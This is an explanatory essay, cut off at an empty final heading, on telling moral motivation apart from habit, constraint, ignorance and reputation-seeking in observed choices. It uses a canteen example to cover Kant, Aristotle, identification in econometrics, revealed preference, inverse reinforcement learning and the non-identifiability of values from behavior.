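# Telling Moral Motivation from Habit, Constraint and Ignorance in Observed Behavior

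## The question and the rival explanations

A person is morally motivated when they act because they care about others or about what is right, and not for reward, approval or ease. An observer sees only what the person does and must infer why, and most acts have several possible reasons. Philosophers have written about this difficulty since antiquity. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists face it when they try to infer people's values from records of their choices.

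The best-known illustration is the shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this is enough to credit him with honesty, because fair prices are also good business in a busy trade. Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, compares two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants more customers, while the other would rather shortchange them and holds back only because it is forbidden. They would act differently on a day when cheating was profitable and nobody could find out, but a customer who has shopped only on ordinary days cannot tell them apart.

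For Kant the trouble went deeper than the customer's limited view. Moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see", and even strenuous self-examination cannot exclude a hidden impulse of self-love. That is a claim about certainty, though, and it leaves room for weaker evidence. Kant's own method suggests where to look for it. He imagines a man who helps others because their happiness pleases him, then imagines the same man so sunk in grief that other people's distress no longer touches him, and considers the case in which he helps anyway. Kant takes away one cause, keeps the rest, and looks at what becomes of the act. (He grants moral worth only to the help that survives the grief. The wider sense of moral motivation covers the sympathetic help too, since a man who helps because he cares about the sufferer is not doing it for pay or applause.)

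### Five explanations of one lunch

Suppose an office canteen serves one meat dish and one vegetarian dish each day, and a worker takes the vegetarian dish nine days in ten. A colleague who notices this concludes that she cares about animals.

Perhaps she does. In that case, her lunch expresses a *value*, something a person cares about for its own sake and would still pursue if informed, unconstrained and choosing deliberately. On this explanation, the one meat lunch was a lapse on a bad day.

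But she may be acting from *habit*, a tendency to repeat an act because she did it before in the same setting, whether or not she still values it. Perhaps she started going to the left-hand counter years ago, for a reason she has forgotten, and still goes there. On the one day she didn't, a delivery trolley blocked the way. Or she may face a *constraint*, which is anything that removes one of a person's options. Perhaps her meetings run late, and on every day but one the meat dish had sold out by the time she arrived.

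*Ignorance*, a false or missing belief about the options or their consequences, would produce the same record. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. In the canteen example, the kitchen uses a convincing meat substitute, which the office worker takes for chicken until somebody puts up a sign on the tenth day.

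She may also like to be known as a person who cares about animals, which would look much like concern for them. She ate alone on the tenth day.

These explanations all fit the nine days and the tenth. They differ over what would have happened at lunches that never took place, so asking about those lunches is the way to tell them apart.

| Explanation | The question that sets it apart | If the explanation is right |
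|---|---|---|
| Concern for animals | Would she still choose the vegetarian dish if the meat had cost no animal anything? | She loses her reason to avoid the meat |
| Habit | Would she still choose it if the two dishes swapped counters? | She takes whatever stands at her usual counter |
| Constraint | Would she still choose it if the meat dish were in stock? | She takes the meat |
| Ignorance | Would she still choose it if she knew what was in both dishes? | She takes the meat |
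| Wish to look good | Would she still choose it if nobody could see or hear of it? | She takes the meat |

If her colleagues also knew that the meat was harmless, the question about harmless meat would not separate concern for animals from the wish to look good, because eating it would not make them think less of her. Only the question about privacy separates these two motives. Each question also has to change one thing at a time. If the firm moved to a new building with a full kitchen, clear labels and private booths, and she switched to meat there, the colleague would still not know which change was the reason.

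A causal diagram shows this structure with arrows that run from causes to effects. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits the invention to Sewall Wright, who first used it to work out how far genes determine the fur color of guinea pigs. In the canteen example, arrows run to her choice of lunch from her values, her beliefs, the available options and her past choices. The wish to look good has no separate arrow because it is one of her values, as is any concern for animals, so it is likely to be the hardest rival explanation to exclude.

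The causes also affect one another. Her past choices shape her beliefs, because if she never tries the meat dish, she never learns how good it is. Her values may have shaped her options, if she took the job partly for its canteen. What she cared about five years ago helped to form the routine she follows today. The colleague sees only the lunch that results from all these causes.

### Identification and the size of the record

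Watching her for longer would tell the colleague more precisely how often she takes the vegetarian dish, but nothing more about why she takes it. If her lunches are independent from one day to the next, a share of 90% measured over ten days has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Over a thousand days, the error shrinks to about one point.

Economists distinguish these two shortages. Lewbel calls a quantity θ *identified* if, given the model's assumptions, θ is uniquely determined by φ, which stands for everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal. In the canteen, φ is 0.9 and θ is the reason for the lunch. All five reasons are compatible with φ = 0.9, so θ is not identified. Koopmans, in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), had already split inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution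 and then from that distribution to the equations that describe behavior. Observing more lunches helps only with the first step.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, argues that larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make, but new kinds of inference require either new knowledge about the people under study or a different way of collecting data. He gives an example in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006). Someone who watched countless people in front of mirrors could not deduce from watching alone whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or some outside stimulus moves both. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of optics and human behavior.

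Another way to collect data is to let a coin flip decide each morning whether the kitchen sets aside a portion of meat for the office worker. The share of days she takes the vegetarian dish when the portion is there, minus the share when it isn't, gives the effect of availability on her lunch, by the same reasoning Lewbel uses for a medical treatment assigned by coin flip. If she takes the vegetarian dish on about 90% of the days when the meat is there, scarcity has not been driving her choice. This simple comparison still assumes that Monday's lunch doesn't affect Tuesday's, which is false if she eats out of habit. Lewbel argues more generally that identification always requires a model, even in experiments.

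Data often narrow the answer to a set of possibilities without picking one, which economists call *partial identification*. Suppose the colleague wants to know how often the office worker takes the vegetarian dish when she really has a choice, and treats ten days as the whole record. If the colleague knows nothing about the kitchen, the meat may have run out on anywhere from none to all of the nine vegetarian days, so the share lies between 0 and 9/10. If the cook remembers running out on at most four days, the worker had a choice on at least six days and took the vegetarian dish on at least five of them, so the share lies between 5/6 and 9/10. Scarcity is then ruled out as the main explanation, on the modest assumption that the cook's memory is good.

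Stronger assumptions would narrow the range further but make the result less credible, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. There are formal results on what choices leave undetermined even when the chooser is perfectly rational, and the canteen example gives only a hint of them.

### Why the reason matters

The colleague can predict tomorrow's lunch without knowing the reason for it, as long as nothing in the canteen changes. If something does change, the prediction becomes unreliable, because models whose predictions match wherever there are data can still make different predictions elsewhere. Manski stresses that the data cannot reveal a model's failure outside their range. One can only judge which model is more plausible, or collect data where the models' predictions differ.

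The reason for choosing a lunch can also affect other choices. A woman who cares about animals may well hesitate to buy a leather sofa, while a habit of walking to the left-hand counter has no bearing on sofas. De Font-Reaulx bases an argument on this kind of connection. People never have the chance to act on most of what they value (he has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom), but their values are connected as means and ends. Someone who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps will value the vaccine, and an observer who knows this want and belief can infer that without ever seeing the choice. To make such an inference, the observer needs to know the value behind an act, not just how often the act occurs.

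The explanation for a choice also matters for the person's welfare. Suppose the canteen manager sees the office worker's record, along with others like it, and drops the meat dish for lack of demand. The worker loses nothing if she cares about animals, but if the meat had always sold out before she arrived, the manager has made permanent the shortage that kept her from the lunch she wanted. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, traces such mistakes to economic theory, which for convenience treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a choice. This is often good enough for modeling behavior but is a poor guide to what is good for someone. A drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it, but the record of choices contains only the drug-taking. De Font-Reaulx raises a related case and leaves open whether giving someone a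 cigarette serves him if he smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless.

Both authors have in mind machines that learn what people value and then act on it. A lunch-ordering assistant that learned from the office worker's record would keep ordering vegetarian food whichever explanation was true, which would serve her under some explanations and thwart her under others. Asking people what they value doesn't fully solve the problem. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, observe that questionnaires tend to produce hypothetical answers that don't match real conduct, while conduct alone leaves values implicit. They propose combining people's actions with the justifications people give for them. This should work well for identifying constraint, because "the meat was gone" is easy to say and check. It should work much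 less well for identifying the wish to look good, because people may give justifications for the same reason.

### Mixed motives and trained virtues

The questions in the table can mislead if the office worker has more than one reason for her choice. Suppose she cares about animals and also has a fixed routine, and either would be enough to make her choose the vegetarian dish. If the dishes swap counters, she follows the vegetarian dish because of the animals. If the meat becomes harmless, she still goes to her usual counter and takes what is there. Since neither change alters her lunch, a careless observer would conclude that neither reason matters. If instead each reason is too weak on its own, removing either one makes her switch, and each can look like the whole explanation. It is usually better to ask how much each reason contributes than to look for one true motive. Kant made a similar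 point when he wrote that duty is much harder to discern in a person who also has a direct inclination to the act.

Aristotle's account of virtue poses an old problem for the contrast between value and habit. In *Moral Virtue*, the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he holds that people acquire virtues by practice, becoming just by doing just acts, and he defines virtue as "a habit or trained faculty of choice". If he is right, an observer who excludes all habitual behavior will also exclude behavior that comes from good character.

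Habituation, for Aristotle, is more than blind repetition. Someone can do a just thing without doing it justly, as they can write a grammatical sentence by luck. To act justly, they must know what they are doing, choose the act for itself, and act from a formed and stable character. These conditions closely match the list from the canteen example. Knowledge excludes ignorance, and choosing the act for itself excludes both Kant's merchant and the diner who wants to be admired. In *Habit, Choice, and Action*, Masi (2025) reads choice as requiring that the act originate in the agent rather than in something external, and notes that Aristotle counts acts done under force or from ignorance as involuntary. Habit is the only rival explanation that cannot be excluded this way, because practice forms the stable character that acting justly requires.

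Part of the difficulty is translation. Aristotle's word for what a virtue is, *hexis*, means an active condition in which a person holds steady, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*. Translating it as "habit" makes it sound like mindless routine. Even in plain English, a habit need not be mindless in a way that counts against the person. *Habits in Action* (Pollard 2002) describes habitual action as repeated and automatic but still under the agent's control, so not deliberating at the counter is weak evidence that the office worker does not care.

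Better evidence would come from how she responds when the routine no longer serves its purpose. She might have trained herself years ago, out of concern for animals, to reach for the vegetarian dish, and now do so without thinking. If she learns that the kitchen makes it with eggs from caged hens and stops taking it, the concern still governs the routine, and Aristotle could call it a virtue. If she is sincerely dismayed but keeps taking it, the concern probably no longer governs the act, which is then a habit in the narrow sense.

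Aristotle's test was whether the person enjoys the act. He held that a man who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he is glad to abstain, but not if he resents it. Kant denied moral worth to the man who helps because he delights in helping. So if the colleague notices that the office worker enjoys her lentils, Aristotle would count it in favor of her character, while Kant would say that it makes her motive harder to determine.

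## What choices leave open even if the person is rational

Suppose the office worker always finds both dishes in stock, knows what is in them, and takes whichever she prefers that day. These assumptions remove most of what could mislead her colleague, but her colleague still can't tell from her lunches what she values. Economists have worked out fairly exactly how much such choices leave undetermined.

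### Consistent choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases alone, without guessing at their thoughts. Someone who buys apples when pears cost no more has revealed a preference for apples. If the buyer is rational, these revealed preferences cannot form a circle. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no such circle, some utility function fits it. A utility function gives each bundle of goods a numerical score, and this one scores every purchase at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded. Economists call the no-circle condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

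In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied this test to generosity. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. Each of their 176 subjects divided tokens several times at different exchange rates. In one round, 40 tokens were worth three points each if kept and one point each if given away. In another, these values were reversed.

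Suppose a subject gives away every token when tokens are worth more points to the subject than to the stranger, so the stranger gets 40 points, and keeps every token when they are worth more to the stranger, earning 40 points. In each round, the subject could have produced the other round's result with tokens to spare, so no utility function that rises with both payoffs fits these choices. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of subjects chose consistently. About 23% kept every token at every rate, 14% always equalized the two payoffs, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more points for it. All three patterns, including the selfish one, pass the consistency test.

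The experiment is good evidence that generosity can be rational, which is what Andreoni and Miller wanted to know, but it doesn't show why people gave. One subject may want the stranger to have the money, and another may want the experimenter to think well of them. If both trade their own points against the stranger's at the same rates, the same utility function fits both. Someone who splits everything evenly out of habit would also pass the test for rationality.

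### How strong is the preference?

The two canteen dishes cost the same, and the office worker takes the vegetarian one on nine days and the meat on the tenth. Under this strict form of revealed preference, a utility function with fixed tastes can fit her choices only if she is indifferent between the dishes. That is a poor description of someone who chooses the same dish 90% of the time.

The usual repair is the random utility model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each dish has a stable value v plus a shock that changes from day to day, such as a craving or a smell from the kitchen. She feels the shocks and takes the dish with the higher total, while her colleague sees only what she takes. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, popular mainly because it keeps the algebra simple) with scale σ, then

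log [P(vegetarian) / P(meat)] = (v_vegetarian − v_meat) / σ

With a probability of 0.9, the left side is log 9, or about 2.2. A value gap of 2.2 with a noise scale of 1 gives this result, and so does a gap of 4.4 with a noise scale of 2. The colleague therefore can't tell a mild preference in a steady person from a strong preference in a moody one, however long she watches. Researchers generally set the scale to 1 and measure value in units of noise, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) do in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the assumption that the shocks follow a Gumbel curve. If the difference between the two shocks followed a standard normal curve, the gap would be 1.28.

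This matters most for comparisons between people. Two workers who both take the vegetarian dish 90% of the time may differ greatly in how much they care about it. Prices can help within one person: if a $3 discount on the meat brings her down to 50%, then the vegetarian dish is worth $3 more to her than the meat, whatever the noise scale.

Noise in her choices is also useful because it can reveal how far apart the two dishes' stable values are. If she always took the dish with the higher value, her colleague would learn nothing about that distance, and couldn't even rule out that the values were equal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward, under which no act is better than any other, makes every possible behavior optimal.

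### Choices that affect tomorrow

So far, each lunch choice has had no effect on later lunches. Now suppose the canteen wants to sell more vegetarian food and gives everyone who takes it a voucher for free coffee with the next day's lunch, whichever dish they choose then. Today's choice now affects tomorrow's lunch, and the colleague has to consider a new rival explanation, that the person may be choosing vegetarian food to get the coffee.

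The standard model describes each situation as a state s, here a day with free coffee or a day without. Taking act a in state s brings a reward r(s,a) and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a next state s′. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 gives the weight of tomorrow relative to today. With the noise scale set to 1, three equations describe a rational person who looks ahead:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)]

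V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Q is the long-run value of an act, today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the act leads. V is the value of being in a state before the day's shocks arrive. Substituting the formula for Q into the formula for V gives what machine-learning researchers call the soft Bellman equation. The last line, the softmax rule, gives the person's policy π, the probability of each act in each state.

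Econometricians and computer scientists reached these equations separately. Econometricians call the subject dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function from observed sequences of actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. Econometricians attribute the randomness in behavior to shocks that only the chooser sees. The most common version of IRL instead adds a bonus for entropy, so that the person in effect likes to act unpredictably. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts imply the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the entropy account strange as a theory of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own choices are.

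IRL now works on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe its use in Google Maps to estimate what travelers want from a route, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. But scale doesn't help with the next difficulty.

Take the softmax rule for two acts in the same state and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel, and taking logs gives

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

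Choice probabilities therefore determine only the differences in long-run value, Q, between acts in the same state. They do not determine the level of Q, or how much of an act's value comes from immediate reward and how much from later reward. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k acts, there are n × k unknown rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain undetermined. In the canteen, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities.

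It is possible to write down every reward function that fits. Choose any number h(s) for each state and define

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

The added terms give the person h(s′), discounted by a day, for moving into state s′, then subtract h(s′) once the person is there. Over time, everything cancels except the subtraction for the starting state, which no later choice can change. Each Q(s,a) therefore falls by h(s). Since the fall is the same for every act in that state, the softmax probabilities don't change.

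Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this operation in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping, a way to add hints to a machine's reward without changing which policy is best. Because the best policy stays the same, someone inferring a reward from the policy alone cannot tell the original from a shaped version. Cao and colleagues prove that, for given transitions, discount factor and noise scale, the rewards related by this operation are the only ones that fit the observed policy. For any value function V, exactly one reward function yields both V and that policy.

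If h equals V, the formula reduces to r_h(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). A learner can therefore always fit behavior perfectly by setting the reward of each act to the log of its probability. Under this reward V is zero in every state, so looking ahead would not change the person's choices. Despite the perfect fit, this reward provides almost no information about the person's motives.

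Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs a person's true reward to understand that person, but not merely to imitate them.

### The dish or the coffee

In the canteen, suppose β is 0.9 and the office worker takes the vegetarian dish on 90% of days, whether or not she has a coffee voucher that day. She may care about animals and value the vegetarian dish 2.20 more than the meat, while placing no value on the coffee. Or she may have no preference between the dishes but value a cup of coffee at 2.44. A vegetarian lunch brings her coffee tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 today. The two rewards differ by a shaping term, with h equal to −2.44 on coffee days and 0 on other days.

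| | She values the dish | She values the coffee | Log choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, vegetarian dish with coffee | 2.20 | 2.44 | −0.11 |
| Reward, meat dish with coffee | 0 | 2.44 | −2.30 |
| Reward, vegetarian dish without coffee | 2.20 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Reward, meat dish without coffee | 0 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Vegetarian share while vouchers last | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Vegetarian share after vouchers end | 90% | 50% | 90% |

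While the vouchers last, her behavior is the same under every column. When the canteen stops the scheme, she carries on as before if she cared about animals, but has no reason to prefer either lunch if she wanted the coffee. The log-probability reward also gives 90%, but only because it attributes the whole appeal of a vegetarian lunch to the lunch itself.

She may have both motives. If the vegetarian dish is worth d more to her than the meat, and a coffee is worth c, her lunches show only that d + 0.9c = 2.20. Whether she acts from concern or for a reward depends on the size of d, but d can't be determined from one equation with two unknowns, and observing more lunches under the voucher scheme won't provide a second equation.

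### What an answer costs

Econometricians usually get a second equation by choosing one act, called an anchor action, and fixing its payoff in every state. They often choose doing nothing or keeping the status quo, and set its payoff to zero. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor is enough to recover all the other rewards if the learner also knows the discount factor and what each act leads to.

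Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because any observed behavior is compatible with it. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards and can yield wrong predictions, even when the model fits the observed behavior perfectly. Both are right, but the second point matters more for a question about motives. If the colleague sets the value of a meat lunch to zero on every day, as seems natural, she assumes that coffee adds nothing to a meat lunch, and she will conclude that the office worker cares about animals.

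Another approach, common in machine learning, is to assume that the reward depends on the state a person is in and not on what they do there. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018), whose method Rawat and Rust review, make this assumption. When a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs, the reward their method had learned from the robot's earlier movements was good enough to train a new, crawling gait. In the canteen, though, the assumption means that neither dish can be better in itself, so only the coffee can explain the woman's choices. Two respectable methods thus lead to opposite conclusions about her from the same lunches. The assumption is especially strong in moral matters because, unless the state includes what happens to the animals, it excludes anyone who cares about what they do as well as what they get.

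An anchor is more convincing when there are independent reasons to accept it. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serial fiction, who can always stop reading. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, good or bad, so it is reasonable to set the payoff of stopping at zero. Sometimes measurement can replace the assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a medical example, in which records of patients' outcomes could establish the average reward of standard care.

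Even with a good anchor, the learner needs to know what the person believes. The usual assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the consequences of their acts match the true probabilities. If the office worker thinks the canteen honors only half of its vouchers, a coffee would have to be worth 4.88 to explain her lunches by itself. If she has never heard of the scheme, it explains none of them. When the reward is obvious, the learner can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues (2025) took it as known that professional tennis players want to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about their own serves.

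The discount factor raises a similar problem. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.9, a coffee would have to be worth 4.39 to account for everything, and someone who gives tomorrow no weight can't be eating lentils for the sake of tomorrow's coffee. Most studies assume a value for β. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that a learner can sometimes infer it from the data, but only by assuming rational expectations and restrictions on the reward.

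The most attractive remedy is to observe the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that the reward is the same in both and that the environments differ enough in the consequences of actions or in how much the future counts. Ending the vouchers is a large enough change. Suppose the office worker then chooses the dish 70% of the time instead of 90%. Both dishes now have the same future consequences, so the new log-odds, 0.85, is the value she places on the dish itself. The other 1.35 came from the coffee, which she must value at 1.35 / 0.9 = 1.50.

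A small change would satisfy the theorem but be nearly useless for estimating the value of a coffee to her. If the canteen begins to lose 5% of the vouchers it owes, her log-odds fall by only 0.045 times that value, so the colleague must divide the observed fall by 0.045 to find it. After a thousand lunches under each regime, the observed fall has a standard error of about 0.15, so the estimated value has a standard error of about 3.3. That is larger than the coffee's value could be even if it explained all of her behavior. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability in general terms. Ending the vouchers altogether would bring the standard error of the estimated value below 0.2.

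The assumption that the reward stays the same is also questionable. The office worker has to notice that the vouchers have stopped, and her moods must not become more erratic. If the scheme ran for years, it may have given her a new taste or habit. Comparing two people, one with vouchers and one without, avoids these problems but requires the two to have the same values, which is close to what the colleague wanted to find out.

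Sometimes a learner has to act in a new environment with none of this help. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits the observed behavior, though it may not be the right one. Others guard against the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious. The rest, including the paper's own method, average over the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious version of averaging, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, favors some behaviors over others before any data arrive. An average may be a sensible basis for action, but it doesn't identify the person's actual reward.

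### Predictions that don't need the reward

A learner can still make some predictions about changed circumstances without knowing which reward is true. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues make this point for econometrics in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021), and van der Laan and colleagues prove it for two useful cases.

Every reward that fits the data gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as acts lead to the same things as before and the discount factor hasn't changed. This is because shaping adds the same amount to the value of both policies. Suppose the canteen manager wants to know how much worse off the office worker would be with meat every day than with the vegetarian dish every day, leaving her daily shocks aside. If she values the dish, she loses 2.20 a day, which adds up to 22 over the discounted future. If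 she values the coffee, she loses a cup worth 2.44 the day after each lunch, and the discounted total is again 22.

The other case is the removal of an option. Suppose the canteen stops serving meat to anyone with a voucher. On days without a voucher, the office worker then takes the vegetarian dish 89% of the time instead of 90%, because taking it now leaves her without a choice the next day. The prediction is 89% whether she cares about animals or coffee, and even the empty log-probability reward gives the same correct figure.

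In all these cases, an act has the same consequences as before, but questions about motive usually ask what someone would do if the consequences were different. For example, would the office worker choose the vegetarian dish if it earned her nothing, or if nobody could hear of it? The candidate rewards lead to different predictions in exactly these situations.

The colleague can still bound the answer. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that data and model together determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and develop methods for bounding the rest. Suppose the office worker in the canteen likes the vegetarian dish at least as much as the meat and doesn't dislike coffee. Her vegetarian share after the vouchers end must then lie between 50% and 90%. If the colleague also knows that a coffee is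 worth no more than 1 to her, the dish must be worth at least 1.30, and the range narrows to 79–90%. The coffee would then account for less than half of her preference.

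## What changes when the person's rationality is unknown

The calculations about dishes and coffee assumed that the office worker looks ahead correctly and errs only at random. Real people also make systematic errors. They follow old routines, misjudge odds and act on false beliefs, and an observer rarely knows in advance which of these errors a person makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer about someone's values without assuming anything about that person's rationality. They split the person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into behavior. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, π = p(R). Habit and ignorance belong to the planner, the wish to look good belongs to the reward, and a constraint belongs to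 the environment. Deciding whether the office worker acts from concern or from habit therefore means deciding how much of π to attribute to R and how much to p.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the learner knows the environment and the entire policy, so further observation would add nothing. In the canteen, the colleague would know what the office worker takes when the dishes swap counters, when the meat is harmless and when nobody is watching. The colleague would then have the answers to all the questions that were supposed to separate the rival explanations. The learner still has to find a pair (p, R) that is *compatible* with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π.

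### Every reward fits

Their first theorem says that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the policy rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that yields π for some reward is still possible.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that reward shaping creates for a rational person. A suitable second environment removes nearly all the doubt when the person is rational, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because an unknown planner may respond to that environment in any way. Reasoning in probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward, the learner has to average over planners, which requires a view about which planners are likely.

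A simplified version of the office worker's policy shows what the theorem allows. She takes the vegetarian dish on ordinary days, but takes the meat when the kitchen serves lab-grown meat, which harms no animal. Most people would conclude that she likes meat and cares about animals. The table gives scores that fit this reading, along with four other pairs that produce the same lunches.

| Explanation | Vegetarian, ordinary day | Meat, ordinary day | Vegetarian, lab-grown day | Meat, lab-grown day | How she chooses |
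|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Highest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the policy whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest score |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest score |
| Sensible, negated | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Lowest score |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. In the indifferent pair, she values nothing and would eat the same lunches whatever she valued. In the greedy pair, her only desire is to do exactly what she does in each situation. In the anti-greedy pair, she hates doing what she does and always picks what she hates most. The last row reverses the sensible explanation, so that she wants animals to suffer and every day chooses the dish that is worse by her own standards.

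These differences matter once a competent assistant starts ordering lunch to maximize her reward. Under the sensible scores, it orders what she would have ordered. Under the indifferent scores, all lunches are equally good, so it could order any of them. Under the greedy scores, it copies her, including her mistakes. Under the scores in the last two rows, it always orders the opposite of what she would have chosen.

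### The cost of not knowing

An assistant that can't tell which row is true might try to hedge, but Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that limits how well hedging can work. The *regret* of a policy under a given reward function is the most reward any policy could get minus what this policy gets. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

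Among the possible reward functions, let R be the one with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. The best policy under −R is the worst under R, so the assistant's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to M. At least one of the two must therefore be M/2 or more, and someone who knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out either R or −R.

For a single lunch with scores between −1 and 1, the worst mistake is to order a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. An assistant that always orders the vegetarian dish risks that full loss. One that flips a coin limits its expected loss to 1, and no rule can guarantee a smaller one. Because this is only a bound on the worst case, it gives no reason to suspect that the office worker wants animals to suffer, but it does mean that her behavior alone can't show that she doesn't.

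### Why simplicity does not help

Four of the five rows look implausible, and scientists often reject implausible explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

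No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, because applying the pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes only one more short instruction. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "return π whatever the reward" and a reward of zero, so all three are close to the shortest possible.

Negating a planner and its reward also adds little to the length of their description. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A person's reward and its opposite therefore belong to planner-reward pairs that produce the same behavior and have almost the same length.

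The other half of the argument is that a sensible pair is considerably longer, because it has to describe a person's errors in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as an error, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side.

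This half is only semi-formal, and Armstrong and Mindermann label its conclusion a conjecture. A sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If the office worker's brain weighs animals against taste, the shortest program for her lunches may contain that weighing. The degenerate pairs, built by wrapping extra code around the program, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The formal results show that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum length, but not that the sensible pair is far from it. However, a sensible pair must also mark which parts of the decision process are goals and which are faults. That probably takes extra code, but nobody has shown how much.

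Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or negating both. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, so the objection barely weakens the first half of the argument.

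Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A penalty for slow programs wouldn't count against the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

These objections weaken the result about negation least, since it doesn't depend on the sensible pair being long. Code that picks the highest score is the same length as code that picks the lowest, and "spare animals" takes about as many symbols as "harm animals". The sensible pair might still be a few symbols shorter than its opposite, and so be narrowly preferred, but there is no general reason to expect this.

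The argument would be less convincing if it condemned every use of Occam's razor. Physics also allows silly explanations, since one can divide the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. But rival physical theories usually predict different results for some possible experiment, which physicists can try to run. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows how every experiment on the person's behavior would turn out, and the explanations in the table still differ on what she wants.

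### Radical interpretation

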